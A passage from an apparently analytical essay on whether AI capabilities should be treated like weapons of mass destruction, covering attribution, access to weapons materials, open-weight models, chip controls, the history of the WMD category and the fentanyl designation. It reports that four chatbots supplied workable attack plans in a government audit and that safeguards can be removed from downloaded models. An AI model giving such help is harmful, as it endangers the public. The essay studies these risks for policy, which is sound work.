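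The comparison needs a third group that uses the model for ordinary design work, with no instruction to hide anything. If many laboratories adopt the same AI design tool, their plasmids may begin to look alike, and the software might then recognise the tool instead of the laboratory. Without the third group, researchers couldn't tell this side effect from deliberate disguise.

In cyber security, testers can record whether defenders notice a model's intrusion into a practice network. This measures detection but not attribution, since defenders may notice an intrusion without knowing who is behind it. Even tracing it to the right computer may not identify a culprit if an AI agent attacked without anyone ordering it to.

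Models can also make attackers easier to find. Someone who plans an attack with a hosted chatbot may leave the company with an account, payment details and a record of the conversation. Running an open-weight model on a private computer leaves the developer with none of these, even if both models get the same score for help with concealment.

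## Accessibility: who can obtain the means

The threat of punishment won't stop attackers who expect to die or escape notice, so a government that fears them has to keep them from getting the means of attack. If a weapon needs scarce materials, few people can build it and inspectors know what to watch. Control is more urgent but also harder when the materials are common, because many people might build the weapon.

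Nuclear weapons were feasible to control because the materials needed to make them are scarce. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written for the US State Department in March 1946, proposed an international authority to run all dangerous atomic work. The plan relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled uranium would control the bomb. States never adopted the plan, but later inspections follow the same logic. Uranium ore is fairly common, but a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large, expensive plants to make. Inspectors can weigh both materials and notice if some is missing.

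Biological weapons alarmed governments because small laboratories could make them cheaply and in secret. This also makes a ban hard to verify. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch violators.

Terrorists became a main concern in the 1990s. The year after the sarin attack in Tokyo, Congress passed a law to prepare American cities for terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. In early 2004, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan admitted passing nuclear technology to other countries, and within three months the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540.

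### What Aum Shinrikyo's money bought

Few private groups have had better resources for making chemical weapons than Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo. It had perhaps 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and estimates of its wealth run from several hundred million dollars to $1 billion. It recruited science graduates and built a plant near Mount Fuji to produce 70 tonnes of sarin. The plant, usually estimated to have cost $10 million to $30 million, never worked as planned. The sect used smaller batches to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen in Tokyo. Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb in Oklahoma City cost roughly $5,000 and killed several times as many people as both attacks together.

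The sect had less success with biological weapons, although a former graduate student in virology ran the work. Its members tried several times to release biological agents, but investigators know of nobody who fell ill. Geneticists later found that the anthrax the sect sprayed from a Tokyo roof in 1993 was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 study. They concluded that such a group would find chemical weapons easier to make than biological ones. They also found that the sect's rigid hierarchy had helped it to start and fund its weapons programmes but had distorted its judgement of their progress. A better-run group with the same money might have done more, so the case is weaker evidence of technical difficulty than it first seems. Despite being badly run, the sect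 killed people with sarin little more than a year after starting work on it.

The wider record also suggests that acquisition is hard. A University of Maryland database covers several hundred cases since 1990 in which non-state actors sought or used CBRN weapons, while another lists more than 200,000 terrorist attacks of all kinds since 1970. Islamic State made mustard agent and used chemical weapons dozens of times, but it held whole cities at the time, including one with a university. Al-Qaeda had a trained biologist work on anthrax before 2001 but apparently did not obtain a usable strain. No group is known to have acquired enough fissile material for a bomb. The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters did obtain anthrax, but the man the Justice Department blamed already worked with it at an army institute.

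An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that terrorists have historically favoured technologies that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the AI threats analysts anticipate remain hypothetical. But dynamite, one of the article's own examples, was a sophisticated innovation in 1867, and terrorists took it up once it was cheap and easy to get. Chatbots are already both, so a preference for simple tools would not keep terrorists from using them.

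### Skill that instructions leave out

One common explanation for these failures is a lack of tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what skilled people can do but cannot fully put into words. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded with written sources alone. Every laboratory that built a working laser had been in personal contact with people who had already made one, and some laboratories with such contact still failed.

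Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1995, after interviewing weapons designers. They argued that the work depended so much on judgement passed between colleagues that a generation without practice could partly lose the ability. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk that took years to reproduce a product another site already made, although it had the written procedures and some of the experienced staff.

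Most of this evidence comes from governments that wanted reliable weapons in large quantities. A terrorist might settle for something much cruder. Tacit knowledge also becomes less of a barrier when commercial products do work that once required skill. Sequencing a gene took a specialist weeks in the 1980s, but a commercial service now does it overnight.

AI models could also lower the barrier by responding to a user's description of what went wrong in an experiment, which a textbook can't do. The laboratories Collins studied got this kind of help, among other things, from their contacts. Models can't supply practice, but researchers can give beginners laboratory tasks to measure how far such advice makes up for inexperience.

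### Joy's knowledge-enabled mass destruction

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". His essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, makes an argument with four premises:

1. Twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction needed rare materials, closely guarded information or large-scale industry, so few could make them.
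2. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics will need neither rare materials nor large facilities. Knowledge alone will be enough to use them.
3. The products of these technologies can copy themselves, so a small release could do enormous damage.
4. Once individuals have this power, some will misuse it.

Joy concluded that humanity should give up the most dangerous lines of research.

The history of nuclear weapons supports the first premise well. The second is the weakest, because it holds only if knowledge that people must gain through practice is as easy to get as knowledge they can download. The third is true of microbes, but self-copying nanomachines are still speculative. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied in 2000 that Joy had ignored society, as though laws and institutions would not change as the technology advanced. The inventor Ray Kurzweil objected to the conclusion,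 arguing that banning whole fields would drive the work underground and deprive defenders of the same tools.

No one has yet caused mass destruction with knowledge alone, but Joy gave no date by which someone would, so the past 26 years don't refute him. AI strengthens his second premise to the extent that software can do work that once needed an expert.

### Bostrom's easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials, a possibility he calls "easy nukes". When physicists first thought of releasing the energy of the atom, they couldn't yet know that a bomb would need material that is very hard to make.

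He argues that it was luck that nuclear bombs are hard to make, since no policy made them so. In any large population, he says, a few people would destroy a city if they could, out of ideology, hatred or greed. Governments can't watch everyone closely enough to stop them all, and states can't be relied on to act together. He concludes that if easy nukes existed, cities would be destroyed until governments gained much stronger powers or civilisation broke down.

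A simple formula shows why the number of people with access matters so much. If $n$ people have access and each has a probability $r$ of using the weapon in a given year, the chance of at least one use is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n .$$

If $r$ is one in ten million, the chance of at least one use in a year is about 0.01% with 1,000 people and about 10% with a million. With 100 million people, at least one use is almost certain.

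The formula wrongly treats everyone with access as equally dangerous. Nuclear laboratories screen their staff, so their workers are probably safer than average, while people who seek out a weapon are probably more dangerous. The formula also assumes that anyone who tries succeeds, but some of Aum Shinrikyo's attempts failed.

VCDNP points out that few non-state actors have gone from interest to action, even though information on causing biological harm has become more accessible over the past three decades. But people seldom attempt what they expect to fail at, so a low rate of attempts while a weapon is difficult to make is weak evidence that $r$ would be too small to matter if making one became easy.

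Imagining a weapon that is easy to make doesn't show that a real one ever will be. Bostrom left that question open, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that no such technology exists. His remedies are more controversial. He considered surveillance of nearly everyone, which a government could use to oppress people as easily as to protect them, and he acknowledged that danger.

### Which barriers remain physical

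VCDNP's experts went through the stages of weapons development, from research to delivery, and asked where AI could help. Their year-long study combined a literature review, interviews, a survey of specialists and a workshop. They distinguished between uplift for people with little skill and "raising the ceiling", which means helping experts do more than they could before.

| Weapon | Where AI could help | What still stands in the way |
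|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Design, simulation and more efficient manufacturing | Obtaining and processing fissile material |
| Biological | Early research, and working out what materials and equipment are needed | Practical skill, and the unpredictability of living organisms |
| Chemical | Research on new compounds, and finding suppliers | Large quantities of ingredients, safe handling and practical skill |

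A group has to master every stage of making a weapon, so help with research alone isn't enough. This barrier is strongest for nuclear weapons, because no model can produce enriched uranium, and weaker for biological weapons, because much of the equipment is also in commercial use. VCDNP concluded that AI's effect so far was "evolutionary" and that capable states had the most to gain. If that is right, tests on beginners miss much of the danger, because they don't measure how much a model helps experts.

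Many of the experts thought that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't put the answers into practice. This is plausible for someone who asks once and gets a page of text, but less so for someone who can return with each new problem for months. The paper is dated September 2025, so the experts were judging models now more than a year old, and the study reports their opinions, not measurements. VCDNP itself expects the need for tacit knowledge to shrink if AI is combined with capable robots or begins to advance science on its own.

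### Models that anyone can download

For software, the equivalent of obtaining a material is getting a model that will help. A company can refuse dangerous requests on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. How long a company's refusals keep a new ability from the public therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

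*Beyond the Binary* describes how the gap between closed and open-weight models widened and then narrowed during 2025. Early that year, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models, OpenAI's closed and DeepSeek's open-weight. A few months later OpenAI and Anthropic released much better closed models, and soon afterwards an update to DeepSeek's R1 brought it close to them again. By August 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reported that open-weight models seemed to match or surpass closed ones in some domains. If the lag in other domains is still the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cite, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model in January could be available for download between July and the following January. The lag in biology or cyber attack may differ from the lag on general tests.

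*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members of Boko Haram, who said the group began using AI years ago. It also cites a November 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office's investigators asked four leading chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to help plan attacks, and all four supplied workable plans, including plans for bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid. These findings show that help with attacks is easy to get, even from hosted models, but Boko Haram's use of AI is not evidence that the group could make a biological weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software,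 and that the effects will build up gradually, with those on propaganda and recruitment likely to be among the most important.

Juelich also wrote, with three others, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard published in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to its causes. This one covers mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

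Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, interviewed another co-author, Stephen Casper. He said the team borrowed its definition of a major event from AI laws. The definition uses the same thresholds as California's law, 50 people and $1 billion. Casper expects the model involved in a very large attack to be either open-weight or closed but poorly safeguarded.

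This expectation is hard to disprove, because only an attack that used a well-safeguarded closed model would contradict it, and after any attack people would be inclined to call the safeguards poor because they had failed. Specifying in advance which safeguards count as adequate would make the prediction stronger. If Casper is right, governments that concentrate on the best-protected models will be watching models that are less likely to be used in an attack.

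### Guarding chips like uranium

Control might again be feasible if AI depended on a scarce input. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes advanced AI chips as that input. It calls on governments to treat them "like we treat enriched uranium", so that terrorist groups and small hostile states can't get them.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to enriched uranium for two reasons. Chips, like enriched uranium, take an elaborate industry to make, and few companies can do it. The amount of computation also largely determines how capable a model is, much as the amount of fissile material affects the power of a bomb. The paper reports a correlation of over 95% between computation and performance on standard tests. It proposes that governments track chip shipments and inventories, add features to chips that reveal their location, and verify that owners have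 retired obsolete ones. It also proposes that developers guard model weights against theft and screen for malicious users, much as companies that sell DNA check orders for dangerous sequences.

These measures could stop a terrorist group from training a leading model, but the group has no need to train one. Every new atomic bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas anyone can copy a finished model without the chips that trained it. Running it takes far less computation. Suppose a model took $10^{26}$ operations to train and uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token. At about two operations per parameter, a million tokens would take

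$$10^6 \times 2 \times 10^{11} = 2 \times 10^{17}$$

operations, or two billionths of the training total. A beginner who wants advice on laboratory work needs one copy of a model and a few chips, and can rent those. Chip controls would do more against a cyber attack in which thousands of copies work at once, because the attacker would need many more chips.

The computation needed to reach a given level of performance also falls over time. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months for language models. At that rate, a model that took $10^{26}$ operations to train could be matched with a sixty-fourth as many four years later. To keep the controls equally effective, governments would have to keep extending them to weaker and more common chips, while the physics of a nuclear bomb stays the same. This problem remains even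 if computation and performance are strongly correlated, because an ability can become dangerous long after it has stopped being the most advanced.

Guarding model weights is closer to what the leaders of 1945 did when they withheld industrial details of atomic energy. But a thief can copy a model without removing the original, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. Participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried that security at many AI laboratories was still closer to that of a university or start-up.

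Better security at American companies would also achieve little if a comparable model were free to download within a year. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the continued open release of advanced American weights, but an American rule would not bind Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. They argue that all great powers have an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, just as the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War. But that treaty let both countries keep their bombs, whereas a ban on publishing weights would require Chinese companies to give up a successful way of winning users.

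## Technologies admitted and left out: do the four criteria explain the record?

Scale, irreversibility, difficulty of attribution and accessibility are all good reasons to fear a weapon. If they were also the reasons states singled out nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, those weapons should score higher on the four criteria than weapons outside the 1948 definition. The table compares these four types with firebombing, landmines and swarms of armed drones.

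| Weapon | Could one attack kill tens of thousands? | Does the damage last or spread? | Is the attacker hard to trace? | Can a small group get it? | In the 1948 definition? | Main worldwide rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No | Yes | Treaty limits who may have it |
| Biological | Yes | Often | Often | With difficulty | Yes | Ban on possession |
| Chemical | Unlikely | Seldom | Sometimes | With difficulty | Yes | Ban on possession |
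| Radiological | No | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Yes | No disarmament treaty |
| Firebombing | Yes | No | No | No | No | Limits on use near civilians |
| Landmines | No | Yes | Often | Yes | No | Ban on possession, without the largest armies |
| Drone swarms | Not so far | No | Sometimes | Increasingly | No | None |

The evidence on scale comes from both estimates and past events. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, estimated that a single aircraft attacking a large city under ideal conditions could kill up to about 3 million people with anthrax and 8,000 with the nerve agent sarin. The deadliest chemical attack on civilians so far, at the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, killed up to 5,000. The best guide for radiological weapons is a 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia, where scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine.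 Four people died, doctors found contamination on about 250 others, and workers had to demolish houses and remove soil.

Firebombing fits the criteria worst. The Tokyo raid of March 1945 killed perhaps 100,000 people in one night, a toll in the same range as Hiroshima's, but incendiary bombs are still classed as conventional weapons. One possible fix is to require lasting or spreading damage as well as scale. This would exclude firebombing, since a burned city can be rebuilt, and keep nuclear and biological weapons, but it would also exclude chemical and radiological weapons. Counting any weapon that meets two of the four criteria would include radiological weapons again, but it would also include landmines.

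Adjusting the weights doesn't solve this, because landmines get nearly the same answers as radiological weapons, and drone swarms nearly the same as chemical weapons, yet only radiological and chemical weapons are on the list. Finer scoring might separate each pair, since an abandoned city centre costs far more than a minefield and sarin has killed more people in one attack than any drone swarm has. But adjusting the scores until they match the list would no longer test the criteria.

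The last column doesn't follow from the one before it either. About 160 states have renounced anti-personnel landmines under a 1997 treaty, although states never classed them as weapons of mass destruction. Radiological weapons have been in that class since 1948, but no disarmament treaty covers them. Why states listed a weapon and how strictly they went on to control it are therefore separate questions.

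### The listed weapon without a treaty

When the UN commission wrote its definition, radiological weapons seemed likely to be developed. The US Army began testing them in Utah in 1949 but gave them up within a few years. By 1970 the disarmament conference in Geneva had endorsed a Dutch view that radiological warfare had little practical significance, according to *New Types and Systems of WMD* (Zaleski, 2011), a history by a former secretary of the conference.

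Nobody wanted radiological weapons, and in 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the main elements of a treaty to ban them. Some other states then wanted the treaty to include commitments on nuclear disarmament. Sweden wanted it to prohibit attacks on civilian nuclear plants, since such attacks can also spread radioactive material, and the idea gained support after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. According to Zaleski, negotiators split the weapons ban from the ban on attacks, merged them and split them again, and had made no substantive progress by 1989. The weapons' low value may have made agreement harder, because states that held out for a wider treaty had little to lose if the talks failed.

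The United States tried again in 2023. The UN General Assembly resolution *Radiological weapons* (2023), adopted that December, urges the Geneva conference to start negotiating a ban on use by states as a first step. Iran had proposed extending the planned treaty to development, production and stockpiling. According to the UN's summary of the committee debate, *First Committee Chair, Concluding Session, Says World without Bedrock Treaties Banning Weapons*, states rejected Iran's amendments by 60 votes to 15, with 78 abstentions, and then approved the American text by 159 to 5, with 13 abstentions.

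Two of the states that abstained disputed whether radiological weapons are weapons of mass destruction, although the 1948 definition names them. Egypt's representative said that there was no known case of their use in a military confrontation, and that their humanitarian consequences could not be equated with those of weapons of mass destruction. Saudi Arabia's representative said that they were a distinct type, not to be confused with such weapons.

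### Stigma, usefulness and inspection

If the four criteria don't explain the record, something else must. Political scientists have offered three main alternatives.

Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), argued that moral stigma set chemical weapons apart, and that neither their cruelty nor their military usefulness fully explains the stigma. At The Hague in 1899, governments renounced shells designed to spread poisonous gas before any army had fired one in war. Later campaigners could appeal to that promise, even after both sides had broken it in the First World War. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in that war, about 1 per cent of the military dead. In 1925, states banned gas and germ warfare but placed no comparable ban on artillery, which had killed far more.

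In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald studied American decisions in four wars from 1945 to 1991 and found that after Hiroshima, officials increasingly treated nuclear use as unthinkable, even against enemies with no nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation explains some of this restraint, since North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful allies, but it explains less of the restraint toward Iraq in 1991.

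Stigma explains well why chemical weapons were on the 1948 list, since the commission was writing down a distinction that diplomats had made for half a century. It explains less well why firebombing was left out, because the bombing of towns had already horrified the public before the war. Britain and the United States then bombed towns in Germany and Japan, and had an obvious interest in keeping their bombers off the list. But the United States also accepted a definition that began with the atomic bomb, which only it had used. Present-day revulsion is also poor evidence of why a weapon was listed, because being on the list adds to the stigma.

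The second explanation is that states give up weapons they don't need. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 fits it well. Germ weapons are hard to control and act too slowly to be of much use to a general, and the United States already had a nuclear deterrent. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying privately that America would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers have kept the weapons they consider most useful.

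Landmines are a more recent test. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. Their governments had come to think they might need the mines, even though the mines were no less cruel than before.

States can more easily accept a ban on a weapon with low military value, but low value doesn't guarantee a ban, and the talks on radiological weapons failed. States also disagree about which weapons are useful. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

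The third explanation concerns inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that an agreement needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating, but not so much that it exposes a country's defences to its rivals. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions. In 2023, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to dual-use technology, asking how easily an inspector can tell military uses from civilian ones and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Agreement is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors must then look closely at much that has nothing to do with weapons.

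Ease of verification helps explain the inspection of nuclear material, which has few civilian uses and leaves measurable traces. It fits less well with biology, where civilian and military uses look alike. States banned biological weapons anyway, without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme despite the ban. Ease of verification therefore explains which bans have inspectors better than it explains which weapons states ban. Vaynman and Volpe ask how easily a technology's military uses can be told apart from its civilian ones, and how widely civilians use it. On both questions, general-purpose AI looks more like biology than uranium, since the same model can serve a hospital and an army.

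Several causes, acting at different times, best explain the record. In 1948 the commission listed weapons that already carried a stigma or had recently alarmed military planners. How strictly states then controlled each one depended more on how much they wanted to keep it and whether they could check on one another. Neither the listing nor the later controls involved a common test that could be applied to an AI capability.

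### Those who would shrink the category

Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb project and later advised presidents on arms control, argued in 1998 that the term "weapons of mass destruction" misleadingly put nuclear weapons in the same class as much weaker ones. He thought chemical weapons especially didn't belong there. The 1993 estimates support him on scale, since the highest figure for anthrax is several hundred times the highest figure for sarin.

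Enemark, who traced the term's political history, would abandon it. He argued that it obscures the unique danger of nuclear weapons, exaggerates the power of chemical weapons and is unhelpful for biological weapons, which call for different defences. The term proved politically dangerous in the run-up to the Iraq war in 2003, when evidence that Saddam Hussein might still have old chemical shells counted as evidence of "WMD", a label that also brought to mind nuclear weapons.

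Someone who accepts the criticism might still hesitate to remove chemical weapons from the class. The separate bans on chemical and biological weapons don't depend on the common label, so most of the law would survive without it. But Resolution 1540 binds all UN members on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons at once, and its sponsors were able to use a phrase that governments already shared. Removing chemical weapons might also look like a concession to governments that still use them, even if its proponents only meant to classify the weapons accurately.

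### Those who would widen it

Attempts to enlarge the class have been more common. In 1994 Congress added ordinary explosives to the definition of weapons of mass destruction in American criminal law. *When Is a Drug a Weapon?* (Del Terzo and Dunne, 2025) counts at least four statutory definitions in federal law and calls this one the broadest, because it sets no minimum scale of harm. Courts have applied it to people who merely possessed pipe bombs. In 2013 prosecutors used it to charge Eric Harroun, an American who had fought in Syria with a rocket-propelled grenade, though he pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. Two of the other definitions require a weapon to be able to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people", a phrase Congress never quantified.

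This extension gave prosecutors a heavier charge but had no visible effect on arms control. Nobody inspects grenade factories the way they inspect enrichment plants. The term can evidently have different meanings in criminal courts and at the UN without either taking much notice.

The American military went further in its 2004 strategy, which introduced the term "weapons of mass destruction or effect" and included cyber attacks on commercial networks. The term didn't catch on, and by 2006 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had returned to "weapons of mass destruction" in their strategy for combating them.

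Efforts at the UN to identify new types of WMD have lasted half a century. The Soviet Union put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda in 1975 with a draft treaty that left the weapons it would ban to be defined in negotiations. A year later Soviet diplomats suggested some candidates, which Zaleski lists: rays that would act on blood and cells, low-frequency sound that would damage internal organs, and genetic weapons that would interfere with heredity. Western governments replied that some of these were varieties of existing weapons. A genetic weapon spread by a microbe, for example, would already be a biological weapon.

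Almost nobody used the 1948 definition to decide whether a particular weapon qualified. The closest thing to a ruling came in 1980, when Sweden suggested that the radiological treaty might cover particle beams, and the Netherlands objected that the 1948 definition didn't include them. Experts who addressed the negotiators the next year knew of no new weapons and disagreed about whether any were possible.

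The UN General Assembly still votes on the item every three years. In the 2020 committee vote, Israel, Ukraine and the United States voted against it. In November 2026 the same committee adopted a new Belarusian text with 177 votes in favour, according to two Belarusian state outlets, SB News' *UN adopted Belarus' resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD* and ОНТ's *В ООН приняли белорусскую резолюцию о предотвращении появления новых видов оружия* (2026). Its co-authors included China, Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan.

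Such majorities are easy to win because the resolution requires so little of states. States have still not added a weapon to the list or agreed on criteria for adding one, and in the 2023 debate Egypt's representative called the conference's past work on new types "quite futile". That is a little harsh, since the Soviet candidates never became weapons and a general ban would have had nothing to prohibit. For the same reason, the future-weapons clause has never been seriously tested.

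Drone swarms might provide such a case. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn argued in 2020 that some swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction, because thousands of armed drones acting together could kill on a large scale and couldn't reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers. Swarms were also developed after 1948, so their age doesn't exclude them as it does incendiary bombs.

The objection is that each drone carries an ordinary explosive, and the Tokyo raid shows that using ordinary explosives in large numbers never put them in the class. Experience so far also counts against the idea, since Russia sent about 800 drones against Ukraine in a single night in September 2025 and killed fewer than ten people. Those drones didn't coordinate with one another as a true swarm would, and Ukraine had practised air defences, so the attack shows only what large numbers of drones can do without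 coordination. Kallenborn's case depends on that coordination, which nobody has yet demonstrated in war.

### Fentanyl, December 2025

On 15 December 2025 President Trump designated illegal fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction, the first time an American president had done so for a narcotic. Executive Order 14367 covers fentanyl made or sold illegally and the main chemicals used to make it. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that American doctors have prescribed for pain since 1968.

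An office in the Department of Homeland Security had argued in 2019 for designating fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction. Resistance inside Trump's first administration stopped the proposal, according to Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* The Drug Enforcement Administration was among the agencies that said they already had adequate tools. Some families of overdose victims then lobbied Trump and his successor, Joe Biden. A 2019 National Defense University study found no evident basis or need for the designation, but a commission set up by Congress wrote in 2022 that illicit opioids had the effect of "a slow-motion weapon of mass destruction".

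In the order, published in the Federal Register's *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), Trump called illicit fentanyl "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic". He gave four main reasons:

- a barely visible amount can kill;
- hundreds of thousands of Americans have died of overdoses;
- sales pay for the violence of cartels and terrorist organisations;
- an organised enemy could use the drug in a large attack.

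At the signing, Trump said that "two to three hundred thousand people die every year". Michigan Public's *Trump designates street fentanyl as WMD, escalating militarization of drug war* (2025) compares this with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's figure of about 48,000 deaths in 2024, down 27 per cent from the year before. Jacobson (2025), a fact-checker at PolitiFact, gives about 42,000 deaths from synthetic opioids, most of them from fentanyl, in the twelve months to April 2025. Trump's number was four to seven times these figures. The order's wording is more defensible because it gives no period, and synthetic opioids killed almost a quarter of a million Americans from 2021 to 2023.

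The order instructs agencies to use several existing powers. The attorney general is to pursue trafficking cases and heavier sentences, and the State and Treasury departments are to act against traffickers' assets and banks. Homeland Security is to look for smuggling networks with intelligence methods developed for WMD. In the most contentious instruction, Trump asked the defence secretary and the attorney general to decide whether fentanyl warranted military resources under section 282 of Title 10. That section lets the armed forces help the Justice Department in an emergency involving a weapon of mass destruction. Soldiers may not normally make arrests or conduct searches under it, but they may do so if it is necessary to protect life immediately and the police can't.

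None of this makes fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction in criminal law, since a president can't amend a statute by order. Del Terzo and Dunne identify three difficulties in charging a dealer under section 2332a. The section requires a weapon "designed or intended" to kill or seriously injure, but fentanyl is a drug. Dealers may be reckless, but they want their customers alive. The section also refers to the "release, dissemination, or impact" of a chemical, which seems to describe gas released in a subway more than a pill sold to a willing buyer.

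Statutes that require a significant number of victims are also hard to apply to the drug, because people die from separate doses in separate sales. The best answer is that some of those statutes depend on what a weapon could do, and a large shipment contains enough of the drug to kill a great many people. But the same reasoning would cover tankers of chlorine unless the owner's purpose also counts.

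Fentanyl can be used as a weapon. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a gas related to it into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen held hostages, and more than 100 hostages died. But Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* points out that domestic and international law already allowed governments to respond if anyone used fentanyl as a chemical weapon. The designation therefore adds least in the case of a chemical attack, where the label fits best.

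Classing fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction had serious defenders. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings told Jacobson that it was plausible because so many people die and many victims don't know they are taking the drug. Terrance Cole, the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration, called fentanyl "a mass-casualty threat, not a routine narcotics case" in DEA's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, though his agency had earlier seen no need for the designation. Both arguments rest on deaths added up over a year, and Del Terzo and Dunne note that handguns would also qualify by that count.

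The government's gains from the WMD order depend mostly on the courts. The government could already freeze traffickers' assets under a 2021 order. If judges accepted that trafficking was a WMD offence, it could also confiscate the assets permanently, on a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction needs. The WMD order has "absolutely no meaning" in international law, according to Anthony Clark Arend of Georgetown University, because selling drugs is not an armed attack. Several experts expected the order to be used mainly as a political argument for military action against Venezuela, although most fentanyl reaches the United States from Mexico.

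American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Prosecutors charged him with narco-terrorism, conspiring to import cocaine and weapons offences, none of which required the new designation. This supports the view of Brendan Green, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, that presidents hardly needed the order to use force, though one case can't show that the order was useless.

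Brookings warns that if governments start designating potent drugs as weapons of mass destruction (WMD), they may weaken controls on the weapons the term was meant for. This is possible, but three decades of prosecuting pipe bombs as WMD haven't had that effect. A more immediate problem is that the order gives only examples of the chemicals it covers. This makes it harder for traffickers to evade the order by altering their recipes, but it also leaves legitimate companies unsure when they might be accused of helping WMD terrorists.

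Trump also set no number of deaths that a substance must cause, so correcting an error of several hundred per cent in the death figures didn't affect the designation, and a further fall in overdoses wouldn't end it. He didn't rank his four reasons or say whether one was enough. If one was, many poisons would qualify for their toxicity, and cocaine would qualify for the income it brings cartels.

An American president could sign a similar order about an AI capability. It could redirect agencies within days, as this one did, but it couldn't bring a model under a criminal statute written for bombs, chemicals, microbes and radiation. Unless the order specified a test and a score, developers, like the chemical companies, would have to guess which of their products it covered.

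## Lists and quantities that existing control regimes use

Officials who run weapons controls check, for example, whether 8 kilograms of plutonium could have gone missing or whether a missile can fly 300 kilometres. They seldom have to decide whether something is a weapon of mass destruction. The rules they apply are based on an amount of material, a machine's performance, a substance's inherent hazard, or the harm that would follow if the substance escaped. Lawmakers could model a rule for AI on any of these, and they have already modelled several on the rules based on amounts of material.

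### Kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, uses a unit called the significant quantity. The agency defines it as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched, meaning at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and 75 kg if it is less enriched.

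The agency uses the significant quantity to plan inspections. Its inspectors have to visit often enough to notice if a state diverts one significant quantity between visits. The quantity doesn't limit how much material a state may own, so a state that declares a tonne of plutonium doesn't break a rule by owning it. The figures allow for material lost in manufacturing, and Moore says it is a mistake to treat them as the minimum needed to build a bomb, as people often do.

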